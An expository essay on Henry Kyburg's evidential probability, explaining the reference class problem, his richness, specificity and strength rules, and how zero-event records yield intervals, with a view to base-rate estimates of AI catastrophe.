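# Kyburg's evidential probability and the choice of reference classes for AI catastrophe

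## What problem was Kyburg trying to solve?

Evidential probability is the American philosopher Henry Kyburg's account of how the known frequency of an outcome in many cases determines its probability in one case. A statement's probability is always relative to a given body of evidence, and it is usually an interval, such as 0.92 to 0.95. Much of the theory deals with the reference class problem, which arises when a case belongs to several groups in which the outcome has different frequencies.

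Life insurance is the standard example. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) describes an insurer who wants the probability that a customer, Alice, will die within the next twelve months. The insurer can't observe that probability directly, so it looks at past customers who resemble her in age, sex, weight and medical history, and uses the share who died within a year as her probability. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1 per cent of insured women of Alice's age died within the year, and 4 per cent of customers with her heart condition. Alice belongs to both groups, so the insurer has two accurate records, one of which makes her death four times as probable as the other.

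The reference class is the set of past customers whose death rate the insurer uses. The target property is the one whose frequency the insurer counts in that class, in this case dying within the year. A direct inference is the step from that frequency to a probability for Alice. The insurer makes this inference relative to a body of knowledge, which is the set of statements accepted as evidence. Here it consists of the mortality records and the contents of Alice's file. If the file omits the heart condition, the insurer can't use the 4 per cent figure and her probability is 1 per cent, although nothing about Alice has changed.

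### The narrowest class

Hans Reichenbach, a German philosopher of science, gave the best-known advice on choosing a reference class. In *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of his 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*, he considers a man of forty with tuberculosis. Men of forty and people with tuberculosis die at different rates. Reichenbach advised using "the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics", in this case men of forty with tuberculosis. A cautious doctor would also order an X-ray and use the death rate among patients with a similar film. The doctor can ignore details that don't change the death rate, such as the first letter of the patient's name.

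Reichenbach defended the advice by counting successful predictions. If half the members of a class have some property, someone who always bets that the next member has it will win half the time. Suppose the class is split into two equal parts, and the property occurs in a quarter of the first part and three quarters of the second. Betting against the property in the first part and for it in the second wins 75 per cent of the time. This argument for using narrower classes makes no claim about what will happen in the single case.

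Narrow classes have few members, and some have none. As Roth and Tolbert point out, an insurer who insists on past customers identical to Alice in every way will find none. The insurer must therefore include people who differ from her, and there are many ways to do that, each with its own death rate. Reichenbach's word "reliable" alludes to this difficulty, but his advice includes no rule for weighing similarity against sample size. For example, twelve past customers very like Alice, three of whom died, may or may not be a better guide than ten thousand who resemble her loosely.

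Reichenbach's advice also fails when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. Roth and Tolbert quote a version of an old puzzle about gatecrashers at a rodeo. A thousand people attended and only ten of them paid. Ten Boy Scouts attended, of whom nine paid, and three Canadians attended, of whom two paid. Alfred, who attended, is both a Canadian and a scout. The rate of non-payment is 99 per cent among everyone at the rodeo, 10 per cent among the scouts and 33 per cent among the Canadians. Reichenbach's advice rules out the 99 per cent, since scouts at the rodeo are a narrower class than people at the rodeo, but it doesn't tell us how to choose between 10 and 33. The class of Canadian scouts would settle the matter, but it has no record of its own because Alfred is its only member.

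Reichenbach knew this. Kyburg and Teng (2001), in *Evidential Probability*, quote a passage from his later work in which he imagines having good statistics for each of two classes but too few for their overlap. The rates in the two classes do not determine the rate in the overlap, so he wrote that the calculus of probability "cannot help in such a case". He thought a logician could only recommend gathering more data.

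Sometimes the published counts are enough to settle a case. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, but only ten people paid in total, so at least one payer was both a scout and a Canadian. If Alfred is the only Canadian scout, he paid. The two rates alone, without the total number of payers, would not settle this. An insurer without enough data can wait for more claims to come in, but Reichenbach's recommendation is little help to someone who has to decide today or who faces a kind of event that has no record.

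### Kyburg's two ideas

Kyburg was born in New York in 1928, studied at Yale and Columbia, and joined the University of Rochester in 1965, where he held chairs in philosophy and, from 1986, computer science. He ran the philosophy department for thirteen years, according to the university's *Henry Kyburg*, and died in 2007. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, a survey of theories of imprecise belief, lists him as a student of the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel, who also taught Isaac Levi. Levi's theory is the closest to Kyburg's. Both start from a body of knowledge, but Levi left fairly open how it fixes a person's probabilities, while Kyburg wrote detailed rules for this. Kyburg's theory has never had a large following, and Peden (2017), in *Confirmation, Decision, and Evidential Probability*, calls it a neglected tool.

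Kyburg and Teng reduce the theory to two ideas. Probabilities should reflect frequencies in the world, and the probability of a particular event should depend on everything known about that event. Together these ideas produce the reference class problem, because the more we know about an event, the more classes it belongs to and the fewer of them have usable frequency data. Kyburg kept both ideas and gave up the assumption that a probability must be a single number.

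Kyburg gives his reason most clearly in *Objective Probability* (2013), a short paper from the 1980s that went online after his death. He first writes out Reichenbach's advice as a procedure. The reasoner lists every class to which the case is known to belong, with the exact proportion of its members that have the target property. If two proportions disagree and one class lies inside the other, the reasoner strikes out the wider class. If they disagree but neither class is known to lie inside the other, the reasoner strikes out both. Whatever proportion remains is the probability. In Alfred's case, the procedure removes every class, so the statement that he failed to pay has no probability.

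Exact numbers make this outcome common, since any two different numbers conflict. Ranges conflict less often. Suppose one knew only that between 5 and 20 per cent of the scouts failed to pay, and between 5 and 60 per cent of the Canadians. These statements are compatible because the first range lies inside the second, so neither has to be discarded. Kyburg therefore allowed statistical knowledge to be expressed as intervals. A class about which nothing is known gets the interval from 0 to 1, so every statement in the language has a probability. Some intervals still conflict, and Kyburg needed further rules for deciding which of them to disregard. If the rules exclude neither of two conflicting intervals, the theory gives an interval wide enough to cover both, which for Alfred would run from about 0.10 to 0.33.

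### Why not a single number?

A more direct argument for intervals is that most knowledge of frequencies is imprecise. In *Knowledge and Uncertainty*, another paper of the same period, Kyburg (2013) remarks that we have every reason to think coins land heads about half the time and no reason to think the true value is 0.49999. A probability based on such knowledge should be equally imprecise.

The same paper gives an example of what goes wrong otherwise. Someone about to draw balls from an urn, with no evidence about their colours, gives a probability of 0.01 that the first ball is purple. If it is, he would raise the probability for the second ball to 0.02, and the order of the draws makes no difference to him. These modest-sounding opinions commit him to being 99 per cent sure that in the long run no more than 11 per cent of the balls drawn will be purple.

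Kyburg does not give the derivation there, but it is short. Let *f* be the unknown long-run share of purple balls. The first opinion makes the expected value of *f* equal to 0.01. The two opinions together make the probability of two purple balls in a row 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, which is the expected value of *f*². The variance of *f* is then 0.0002 − 0.0001 = 0.0001, and its standard deviation is 0.01. A share of 11 per cent is ten standard deviations above the expected value. By Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution, the chance of a share at least that far from the expected value is at most 1 in 100. So a man who has never seen a ball from the urn holds a firm view about its contents. No such view would follow if he had answered with the interval from 0 to 1.

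Kyburg explains the interval's practical meaning through a ticket that pays one dollar if a statement is true. A person whose probability for the statement runs from *p* to *q* should not sell the ticket for less than *p* dollars or pay more than *q* dollars for it. In *Semantics for Interval Probabilities*, Kyburg gives the example of Charles. We know only that he is forty and belongs to a population where between 92 and 95 per cent of men of forty survive another year, so the probability that he does is the interval from 0.92 to 0.95. Nobody should sell a dollar ticket on his survival for less than 92 cents or pay more than 95 cents for it, and the evidence doesn't settle whether to buy or sell at prices in between.

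### Frequencies, beliefs and evidence

Kyburg's position is easiest to understand as falling between two older ones. A frequency theorist holds that a probability is a fact about a class, such as the share of coin tosses that land heads or of seventy-year-old men who live to seventy-one. That fact does not depend on what anyone knows or believes. On this view, a single case has no probability. Kyburg notes that the only frequency that applies directly to one particular man of seventy is 1 if he survives and 0 if he does not. Reichenbach accepted this. In *Probability and Induction* he denies that a single throw of a die has a probability of 5/6 of showing something other than a one. He holds that the 5/6 belongs to the class of throws and that the gambler only uses it as a "weight" for his bet. Kyburg wanted single cases to have probabilities, because people act on those.

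Single cases present no difficulty for the subjective theory, because it treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. The theory requires only that a person's degrees of belief be coherent, meaning that they obey the probability axioms. Two people with the same evidence may therefore hold very different probabilities without either being mistaken. Kyburg objected that this view makes any coherent distribution of belief as good as any other.

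Subjectivists can reply with a theorem proved by Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who did most to develop their theory. It shows that two people who start with very different probabilities will come to agree as closely as one likes if they watch enough trials, provided that both think the order of the trials is irrelevant and neither starts with a probability of 0 or 1. Kyburg objected that for any fixed number of trials, however large, some initial disagreements are big enough to survive them, and the subjective theory does not rule these out. He conceded that people's actual probabilities may not differ so much, but answered that small differences in some probabilities can produce large differences in others, though he did not work through a case there. Kyburg has the stronger argument when trials are few, because the theorem guarantees close agreement only after enough of them.

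Interpreting probabilities as degrees of belief also doesn't remove the need to choose a reference class, as Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. A subjectivist who wants her opinion about Alice to respect the mortality tables still has to decide which table to use.

Kyburg argues that what a body of knowledge makes probable does not depend on who has it, just as what logically follows from a set of premises does not depend on who accepts them. Rudolf Carnap had also tried to make probability objective in this sense. He looked for a measure over the sentences of a formal language that logic alone would fix, but he never found one that satisfied him. Kyburg based probabilities on observed frequencies instead.

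On Kyburg's account, two people with the same body of knowledge must arrive at the same interval, but they may still disagree about what belongs in that body of knowledge and which groupings of cases should count as reference classes. These disagreements are minor for an insurer with extensive records and settled categories, but they become serious when there are few recorded cases and every grouping can be disputed.

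Human extinction caused by artificial intelligence, or AI catastrophe, is such a case. People who discuss it often give it a probability. The subjective theory permits nearly any figure, and de Finetti's theorem gives no reason to expect people's figures to converge, because there have been no trials. A strict frequency theory permits no figure. Kyburg's theory requires a class to which the development of advanced AI belongs and a record of how often the target property occurred in that class. Writers have proposed several classes, including dangerous technologies, species displaced by more capable ones, and past predictions of doom. These classes have different frequencies, and none of them plainly contains the others, as in Alfred's case. Nobody appears to have published an application of Kyburg's rules to AI catastrophe. Applying them means determining which of these frequencies, if any,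 are relevant, and whether they narrow the interval from 0 to 1 that the theory assigns when nothing is known.

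## How do the rules turn conflicting statistics into one interval?

Kyburg's procedure starts from the same list of classes as Reichenbach's but gives each class an interval instead of an exact proportion. The reasoner then applies three rules in a fixed order. The first two, richness and specificity, delete intervals from the list, and the third, strength, computes a single interval from those that remain. Richness and specificity apply only when two intervals conflict, so the result depends heavily on what counts as a conflict.

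### The list of classes

The reasoner first collects every statement that she knows to have the same truth value as the one whose probability she wants. The equivalence condition gives all these statements the same probability, so statistics about any one of them apply to the rest. In *Epistemological Relevance and Statistical Knowledge*, a paper from the late 1980s, Kyburg (2013) imagines someone who will choose chocolate ice cream if and only if the next toss of a coin lands tails. Statistics about coin tosses then give a probability of about a half that he will choose chocolate. Kyburg believed that the equivalence condition guarantees some relevant statistic for any statement, however unusual its subject.

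A class *R* goes on the list if the reasoner knows that her statement is true exactly when some individual *t* has some property *T*, that *t* belongs to *R*, and that the proportion of members of *R* with *T* lies between *l* and *u*. The class then contributes the interval [*l*, *u*], or [0, 1] if she has no figures for it. To keep contrived groupings off the list, the theory allows only classes and target properties built from a vocabulary fixed in advance, which the three rules do not determine.

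Even so, the list can be long. Ronald Loui, who wrote an early computer implementation of the rules at Rochester, used a baseball game as his example in *Computing Reference Classes* (Loui 2013, first published in 1986). The New York Mets are about to play at home, with Dwight Gooden pitching and Keith Hernandez batting. The game belongs to the classes of Mets home games, home games that Gooden pitches, and home games in which Gooden pitches and Hernandez bats. It also belongs to the class of games identical to it in every respect, which has no record, so the rules need a way to pass over narrow, uninformative classes.

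### Conflict

Two intervals conflict when neither lies inside the other. For example, [0.30, 0.50] conflicts with both [0.70, 0.90] and [0.40, 0.80], even though it overlaps the second. It does not conflict with [0.10, 0.60] or [0, 1], because it lies inside both.

Two intervals can conflict under Kyburg's rules even when they overlap. Suppose the Mets win between 40 and 80 per cent of their home games and between 30 and 70 per cent of the games in which Hernandez bats. Both statements would be true if each rate were 50 per cent, but Loui points out that Kyburg does not keep only the common part, from 40 to 70 per cent. The intervals describe different classes whose rates need not be equal, so the common part is not an estimate of either rate.

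Kyburg treats nested intervals as agreeing, because a reasoner who knows only that one rate lies between 0 and 1 has no reason to think it differs from another that lies between 0.30 and 0.50. He then chooses between them by strength.

### Richness

When a statistic from a full joint distribution conflicts with one from a marginal distribution, the richness rule deletes the marginal one. A joint distribution gives the frequency of each combination of features, while a marginal distribution gives only the frequencies of one feature.

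Kyburg illustrates the point with a room that contains ten urns and 100 balls, 50 of them black. Nine of the urns hold four black balls and one white ball each. That accounts for 45 balls, 36 of them black, so the tenth urn holds 55 balls, of which 14 are black. Someone picks an urn at random, then picks a ball at random from that urn, and labels it number 18. Nine times out of ten the ball comes from an urn in which 80 per cent of the balls are black, and one time out of ten it comes from the urn in which about 25 per cent are. The frequency of black balls in draws of this kind is

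0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 14/55 ≈ 0.745.

Ball 18 is also a ball in the room, and half the balls in the room are black, so the reasoner has two conflicting exact figures, 0.745 and 0.50. She can't resolve the conflict by choosing the narrower class, because a two-stage draw is an event and the class of such draws is not a subset of the balls in the room. The richness rule removes the 0.50, because that figure is based on the balls' colours and not on their urns. This is clearly right, since 0.50 would be correct if every ball had the same chance of selection, but each ball in the nine small urns has a chance of 1 in 50 and each ball in the large urn 1 in 550.

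The result depends on what the reasoner knows about the draw. If she knows only that number 18 is a ball in the room, she has no joint distribution to apply and keeps the 0.50. In the 1980s Kyburg called this rule the Bayesian principle, because the 0.9 and 0.1 serve as prior probabilities and the frequencies within the urns serve as conditional probabilities.

### Specificity

When two of the remaining statistics conflict and the reasoner knows that one class is a subset of the other, the specificity rule deletes the statistic for the wider class. This is Reichenbach's advice, restricted to cases of conflict.

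The usual illustration is Tweety, a bird. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg (1990), in *An Evidential Probability Shell User's Manual for version 1.00*, describe a program that applied several versions of the rules, and they ran it on invented records. Of 100,000 birds, 90,000 could fly, and of 1,000 penguins, one could. The program converted these counts into intervals of [0.898, 0.902] for birds and [0.0002, 0.0055] for penguins. Given only that Tweety is a bird, it returned the bird interval as the probability that Tweety can fly. Once they added that Tweety is a penguin, the two intervals conflicted, and the program deleted the bird interval and returned the penguin one. They then varied the confidence level used to compute the intervals. The penguin interval ran from 0.0001 to 0.0084 at 99 per cent confidence and from 0.0006 to 0.0017 at 51 per cent, but the program used the penguin record instead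 of the bird record every time.

A further fact can reverse the result again. Kyburg imagines a rare kind of penguin that flies. If Tweety is one, the statistics for that kind replace those for penguins in general, and Tweety probably flies after all.

The specificity rule applies only if the reasoner knows that one class lies inside the other, not if she knows merely that the classes overlap.

### Strength

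The relevant statistics are the intervals that remain after applying richness and specificity. If none of them conflict, they are nested, and strength selects the narrowest. If some conflict, strength takes a cover, the smallest interval that contains all the intervals in a given set.

The simplest case is a Quaker who is also a Republican. In Kyburg's example, 90 per cent of Quakers are pacifists and 20 per cent of Republicans are. Neither group contains the other, and nobody has counted the pacifists among Quaker Republicans, so neither richness nor specificity applies. The probability that the man is a pacifist is therefore the cover of the two figures, [0.20, 0.90].

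With more than two intervals, the reasoner has to decide which ones the cover must include, and does so using difference sets. A set of relevant intervals is a difference set if it includes every relevant interval that conflicts with any of its members. The reasoner works out the cover of every difference set and takes the shortest cover. This is called the minimal cover under difference, and it is the evidential probability.

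Suppose the relevant intervals are [0.10, 0.20], [0.30, 0.40] and [0.05, 0.90]. The first two conflict, so neither is a difference set alone, but together they form one with the cover [0.10, 0.40]. The interval [0.05, 0.90] conflicts with neither and forms a difference set alone. The shortest cover is [0.10, 0.40], so that is the evidential probability. Under this definition, the reasoner can ignore a vague statistic that conflicts with no other, but she cannot keep a sharp statistic and ignore another that conflicts with it. In general, if an interval conflicts with nothing in a group of intervals linked by conflict, and contains one of them, it must contain them all. The groups are therefore nested, and the evidential probability is the cover of the innermost one.

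A cover may not contain the true frequency in the class where the reference classes overlap. The share of pacifists among Quaker Republicans could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, since the few Quakers who become Republicans might be the ones who are not pacifists. In the rodeo example, Alfred's cover ran from 0.10 to 0.33, but the rate of non-payment among Canadian scouts was 0, because he was the only one and he paid.

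Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg (2013), in *A Modification to Evidential Probability*, a conference paper from 1991, accept this point but defend the cover on practical grounds. They note that set theory alone cannot narrow the interval from 0 to 1 for the overlap of two classes, and they reject that interval as useless. They add that conflicting evidence ought to weaken a conclusion, and that a cover does weaken it. Using a cover assumes that the rate in the overlap is no more extreme than the rates in the two classes. That assumption is risky when two causes reinforce each other. For instance, if each of two habits causes a disease, people with both may fall ill more often than people with either one, and the cover will then be too low.

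### When a broad class displaces a narrow one

A narrower class does not automatically take priority, because specificity applies only when intervals conflict. Suppose the Mets win between 30 and 50 per cent of their home games, and there is no record for home games in which Gooden pitches and Hernandez bats. The interval for the narrower class is [0, 1]. It contains [0.30, 0.50], so the two do not conflict, specificity does not apply, and the strength rule selects the interval for home games in general. If the interval were [0.10, 0.60] for the narrower class and [0.40, 0.80] for home games, the two would conflict because neither contains the other, and the narrower class would take priority.

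In *Semantics for Probabilistic Inference*, a paper from the early 1990s, Kyburg (2013) considers a Mormon who applies for life insurance. The insurer knows the death rate in the wider population fairly exactly but the rate among Mormons only roughly, and the interval for Mormons contains the interval for the wider population. Kyburg holds that the insurer should use the rate for the wider population, and may depart from it only on learning that Mormons die at a different rate, which means having an interval for Mormons that conflicts with the one for the wider population.

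Kyburg describes strength as one of the more controversial features of his theory. The main argument for it is that there is hardly any data on the narrowest classes, so if they always took priority, the theory would almost never give a useful answer. On Kyburg's account, the insurer who applies the rule concludes only that her rough knowledge about Mormons adds nothing to her evidence about the applicant, not that the death rate among Mormons lies within the exact interval.

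An awkward consequence of this reasoning is that a little more evidence can make the answer much less precise. Suppose, with invented figures, that the broad class has the interval [0.30, 0.50] and the narrow class [0.28, 0.90]. The intervals are nested, so the answer is [0.30, 0.50]. Now suppose a few more observations raise the lower end for the narrow class from 0.28 to 0.31. The intervals are no longer nested, so they conflict, specificity deletes the broad class, and the answer becomes [0.31, 0.90]. This is almost three times as wide as before, and its upper end has risen from 0.50 to 0.90. A defender can correctly reply that any rule that excludes vague classes must start to include them at some point, but this does not explain why the answer should change so much when the evidence has changed so little. The reasoner already knew before the extra observations that the rate in the narrow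 class might be as high as 0.90, and she disregarded it.

When an outcome has never been observed in a class, the interval for that class starts at 0. If two different intervals both start at 0, one lies inside the other, so they do not conflict and the specificity rule eliminates neither. The class with the narrowest interval then determines the probability, even if its members only loosely resemble the case in question.

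### Hungry agent, four statistics

The berries example, which Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg credit to the computer scientist Jerry Feldman, shows how strength works when several classes are in play. A hungry agent has found some berries that are red and soft. They grow in a particular region, and today is a rainy day. The agent has a record for each of these four classes of berry:

| Class | Share good to eat | Conflicts with |
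|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.70 to 0.90 | rainy day, soft |
| Picked on a rainy day | 0.30 to 0.50 | red, this region |
| From this region | 0.70 to 0.75 | rainy day, soft |
| Soft | 0.35 to 0.45 | red, this region |

The agent has no joint statistics and does not know that any of the classes lies inside another, so all four intervals remain after the richness and specificity rules are applied and reach the last stage.

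Kyburg's 1991 rule returns the narrowest cover that does not conflict with any interval on the list. The narrowest cover of a conflicting pair is [0.35, 0.75], from region and soft berries, but it conflicts with the red-berry interval, which extends above it, and the rainy-day interval, which extends below it. The cover [0.35, 0.90] still conflicts with the rainy-day interval, and [0.30, 0.75] with the red-berry one. The rule therefore returns [0.30, 0.90], the only cover that contains all the intervals. The definition in terms of difference sets gives the same result. Red conflicts with rainy day, rainy day with region, and region with soft, so any difference set that contains one of the four must contain them all.

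Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg proposed a different algorithm. It takes the cover of every conflicting pair, then deletes the original intervals and repeats the process on the covers. The first round produces four covers:

- [0.30, 0.90] from red and rainy day
- [0.35, 0.90] from red and soft
- [0.30, 0.75] from rainy day and region
- [0.35, 0.75] from region and soft

In the second round, [0.35, 0.90] conflicts with [0.30, 0.75]. The algorithm replaces them with their cover, [0.30, 0.90], which is already on the list. That leaves [0.30, 0.90] and [0.35, 0.75]. These are nested, so the algorithm stops and returns the narrower one, [0.35, 0.75].

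The agent can reach the same answer more quickly. It takes the narrowest interval on the list, the one for the region, and strikes out every interval that contains it, which removes the interval for red. It then takes the narrowest interval left, the one for soft berries, and strikes out the interval for rainy days, which contains it. The answer is the cover of the two intervals the agent took.

After an interval has contributed to a cover, Kyburg's 1991 rule keeps it on the list, where it can still conflict with narrower covers, whereas the modified algorithm deletes it. With the deletion, the records for red berries and rainy days can no longer rule out [0.35, 0.75]. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg also print the 1991 rule as a loop, which never ends as written because the intervals it keeps go on conflicting. The loop has to stop when a round produces no new interval.

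Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg argue that weak evidence should not undermine a stronger conclusion with which it is consistent. The record for red berries is consistent with the record for the region but less precise. If the agent had only these two records, the strength rule would ignore the one for red berries, and it is hard to see why that record should raise the upper end of the interval once other records are added. The two methods can give very different results. Given the intervals [0.30, 0.40], [0, 0.50], [0.40, 0.70] and [0.40, 1], Kyburg's rule returns [0, 1], which is uninformative, while the modified algorithm returns [0.30, 0.70].

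They also raise an objection to their own proposal, which is that a reasoner ought to use all her information, and deleting intervals conflicts with that aim. They compare the modified algorithm to a panel of agents who have each seen only some of the records, and they concede that the agents would not hold their opinions if they knew what the others knew. In the berry example, the modified algorithm gives an upper limit of 0.75 even though, for all the agent knows, 85 per cent of red berries are good to eat. But applying strength also discards information whenever an exact statistic replaces a vague one, so someone who accepts this in the case of the Mormon applicant has little reason to reject it here.

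The modified interval either lies inside the original one or coincides with it. The two methods give the same result when no intervals conflict or when no interval lies inside another. A cautious reasoner can therefore compute both and use the difference to see how much the answer depends on the disputed choice of method.

### How the rules changed

Kyburg revised the rules for forty years, mostly in how they handle deadlocks such as the Quaker Republican. Loui dates the first definitions to 1961. He treats a 1974 version as the complete presentation and a 1983 paper as a more cogent statement of it. The procedure Loui implemented does not use covers. The program looks for the narrowest interval that dominates every interval it conflicts with. A statistic for a subset dominates a statistic for the wider class. If neither of two conflicting intervals dominates the other, the program can use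 neither and has to find another class, usually one with a weaker statistic.

Loui's own contribution was a way of constructing such a class. Take the Quaker Republican again. Loui would form pairs consisting of one Quaker and one Republican, and keep only the pairs in which both are pacifists or neither is. If a proportion *x* of Quakers and a proportion *y* of Republicans are pacifists, then the proportion of the remaining pairs in which both are pacifists is

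*xy* / (*xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)).

With *x* = 0.9 and *y* = 0.2, this comes to 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69. Because the pairs take account of both original classes, their statistic dominates the two conflicting ones, which leaves a single number. Loui calls a class of pairs a product class, and later papers call the method the cross-product construction.

Loui acknowledged that the construction embeds a kind of independence assumption. The formula gives the true proportion if half the population are pacifists and if being a Quaker is independent of being a Republican, both among pacifists and among everyone else. The assumption that half the population has the outcome causes the most error when the outcome is rare. Two classes that each have a rate of 1 per cent would combine to give about 1 in 10,000, a hundredth of the rate in either class.

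Kyburg endorsed the cross-product method in the 1980s and gave it up around 1990. Murtezaoğlu and Kyburg report that they changed their minds while writing and testing their program. They had found clear counterexamples, the results were not always intuitive, and the number of products to compute roughly doubled with each extra class. In one case from their sample session, an object belongs to four classes with the intervals [0.10, 0.20], [0.50, 0.54], [0.10, 0.53] and [0.10, 0.60], and the second class is a subset of the first. Although the rate is at least 10 per cent in all four classes, the cross-product method returned an interval from about 0.012 to 0.665, while the method based on covers returned [0.10, 0.54].

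The grounds for deleting a statistic changed less. Kyburg's late-1980s paper on epistemological relevance lists three principles for doing so. The subset principle became specificity, and the Bayesian principle became richness. Under the supersample principle, the reasoner ignores the figures from a sample once she has a larger sample that includes it. Kyburg wrote that he had seen no example that required a further principle, at least where frequencies are known exactly or not at all. His only answer for the Quaker Republican in that paper was that the relevant proportion might be anything from 0 to 1. The cover rule of 1991 narrowed this to the interval from 0.20 to 0.90.

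Kyburg and Teng covered evidential probability in a chapter of their 2001 book, and in 2002 Kyburg summarised the theory as three principles, which he called richness, specificity and precision (also known as strength). He listed no separate principle for samples. The probability is the cover of the intervals that the principles do not rule out.

Applying the rules one after another also changes some results, because a deleted interval no longer affects the others. In another example from the 1990 manual, an object belongs to class A with the interval [0.10, 0.20], to class B with [0.30, 0.40], and to class C with [0.15, 0.45], and C is a subset of A. The intervals for A and C conflict, so the specificity rule deletes A's. The manual's program returned C's interval, [0.15, 0.45], rather than B's narrower one, because B conflicted with A and did not dominate it. Under the later definitions,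 the reasoner deletes A's interval before applying the strength rule to B and C. B's interval lies inside C's, so the result is [0.30, 0.40].

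## How does a count of past cases become an interval?

The rules for resolving conflicts take intervals as inputs, but a historical record contains counts. Kyburg derives intervals from counts by direct inference, this time treating the sample as the single case and resemblance to the population it came from as the target property.

### From a sample to its population

Suppose someone draws 100 balls from an urn of unknown composition, replacing each one, and 62 are white. It follows from arithmetic alone that, whatever the urn contains, the share of white balls drawn is within 0.1 of the share in the urn in about 95 per cent or more of all possible sets of 100 draws.

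Her sample belongs to the class of all such sets of draws, so the probability that it matches the urn to within 0.1 is at least 0.95. It matches that closely if and only if between 52 and 72 per cent of the urn's balls are white. By the equivalence condition, that statement about the urn also has a probability of at least 0.95. If she will tolerate a 5 per cent risk of error, she accepts the statement into her body of knowledge. A second direct inference then gives a probability of 0.52 to 0.72 that the next ball is white.

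Statisticians traditionally distrusted inference from a sample to its population, which they called inverse inference. Using Bayes' theorem for this requires a prior probability distribution over the possible compositions of the population, and usually nobody knows one. In *The Scope of Bayesian Reasoning*, Kyburg (1993) accepts using the theorem when known frequencies supply that distribution. For other cases, he had argued since 1959 that direct inference "is all we need".

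In Kyburg's system, a statistic in the body of knowledge describes an outcome's long-run frequency, not its frequency in the recorded cases. The difference matters most when the outcome has never occurred. If none of 81 inventions caused human extinction, the recorded frequency is 0, but the long-run frequency may be higher, and the probability that the next invention causes extinction depends on the long-run frequency.

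### Confidence intervals and Fisher's argument

A count of past cases becomes an interval through the same arithmetic as an ordinary confidence interval. Kyburg (2013) describes this arithmetic for counts in *Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning*, a paper from the 1980s. For each possible long-run rate, the statistician finds a range of sample frequencies that would include at least, say, 99 per cent of samples. The confidence interval contains every rate whose range includes the frequency she observed.

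Jerzy Neyman, who developed the theory of confidence intervals, held that the 99 per cent describes only how often the procedure succeeds over many uses, and that a particular interval either contains the true rate or does not. Kyburg applies the 99 per cent to the particular interval, as an insurer applies a death rate to a particular customer. He cites the statistician Allan Birnbaum's observation that people can learn not to talk this way but that it is hard to know what else to think.

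The British statistician R. A. Fisher had argued the same way in what he called the fiducial argument. *Evidential and Practical Certainty* (Kyburg 1989) illustrates this reasoning with a distance measurement. An instrument whose errors are roughly normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.05, gives a reading of 23.40. Errors of more than three standard deviations are very rare, so the reasoner accepts that the distance lies between 23.25 and 23.55. She needs no prior opinion about the distance, because she relies only on the frequency of errors. If a second reading were 23.50, she would replace this interval with one centered on the average of the two readings, from about 23.34 to 23.56.

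Fisher never gave a satisfactory general account of when the argument is legitimate, and his critics found cases in which it led to inconsistent results. Kyburg holds that it is legitimate when the reasoner has no better reference class for her sample. If she already knows that the distance is exactly 23.00, she learns nothing about it from the reading of 23.40, and she can no longer treat the reading's error as typical. Similarly, if she already knows the long-run frequency of some outcome from theory, she should keep that figure rather than replace it with an interval from a sample.

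### When the outcome has never occurred

A zero-event class is one in which the target property has never been observed. Suppose its long-run rate is *p* and the cases are independent. The chance that *n* cases in a row lack the property is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Let *e* be the acceptance level, the risk of error the reasoner will tolerate. She rejects every rate that would make her record less probable than *e*. The highest rate she can't reject satisfies

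(1 − *p*)^*n* = *e*, so *p* = 1 − *e*^(1/*n*),

and she accepts the interval [0, 1 − *e*^(1/*n*)]. The formula gives these results:

| Cases, none with the target property | Interval at *e* = 0.01 | Interval at *e* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 to 0.40 | 0 to 0.28 |
| 81 | 0 to 0.055 | 0 to 0.036 |
| 1,000 | 0 to 0.005 | 0 to 0.003 |

At the 1 per cent level, nine harmless cases are compatible with a rate of harm as high as 40 per cent. For a long record of *n* harmless cases, the upper limit is roughly 4.6/*n* at that level and 3/*n* at the 5 per cent level, so ten times as many cases make the limit about ten times smaller. The lower limit stays at 0 however long the record is.

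The formula puts the whole risk of error on the upper limit, which is appropriate if the reasoner decided in advance to state only that limit. If she had planned to state a lower limit too and divided the risk equally between the two, the upper limit for nine cases would be 0.44 instead of 0.40.

When every case has had the target property, the same reasoning gives a lower limit. If all five of five cases had it, the reasoner rejects any rate *p* for which *p*^5 is less than *e*. She accepts an interval from about 0.40 to 1 at the 1 per cent level, and from about 0.55 to 1 at the 5 per cent level. At the stricter 1 per cent level, five cases out of five are therefore still compatible with a rate below one half.

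The supersample principle, which gives a larger sample priority over any smaller one inside it, applies to these limits too. Kyburg describes someone testing whether 20 per cent of draws from an urn are black. In her first sample 22 per cent are black, which makes the hypothesis quite probable. She keeps drawing, and 30 per cent of the enlarged sample is black. This may make the hypothesis very improbable, and she should use this probability instead of the first.

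Zero-event classes need the supersample principle. Suppose 81 inventions have proved harmless and the 82nd causes the catastrophe in question. At the 1 per cent level, the upper limit is about 0.078 for all 82 cases and 0.055 for the first 81 alone. Both intervals start at 0, so a reasoner using only the strength rule would choose the narrower one and ignore the only catastrophe on record. The supersample principle prevents this by deleting the smaller sample's interval before the strength rule is applied.

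### A single number from the same record

Many forecasters would summarise a record of no events with a single number, often calculated using the Jeffreys prior. This prior distribution spreads probability over all possible rates, with more of it near 0 and 1 than in the middle. After *k* events in *n* cases, the expected rate is (*k* + ½)/(*n* + 1). With no events this becomes 1/(2*n* + 2), which is 0.05 for 9 cases, 0.006 for 81 and 0.0005 for 1,000. The estimate falls as harmless cases accumulate but never reaches zero.

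In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, a collection of base rates for risks from advanced AI, Freitas-Groff calculates both kinds of figure for inventions that once seemed threatening. The Jeffreys estimate of the chance that one causes human extinction over fifty years runs from 0.61 to 6.33 per cent, depending on how he groups the inventions. He also calculates the extinction rate above which the record of survival would have been less than 1 per cent probable, which is the zero-event calculation at *e* = 0.01, and gets figures from 5.53 to 48.7 per cent. The formulas give the lowest figure of each kind for 81 cases.

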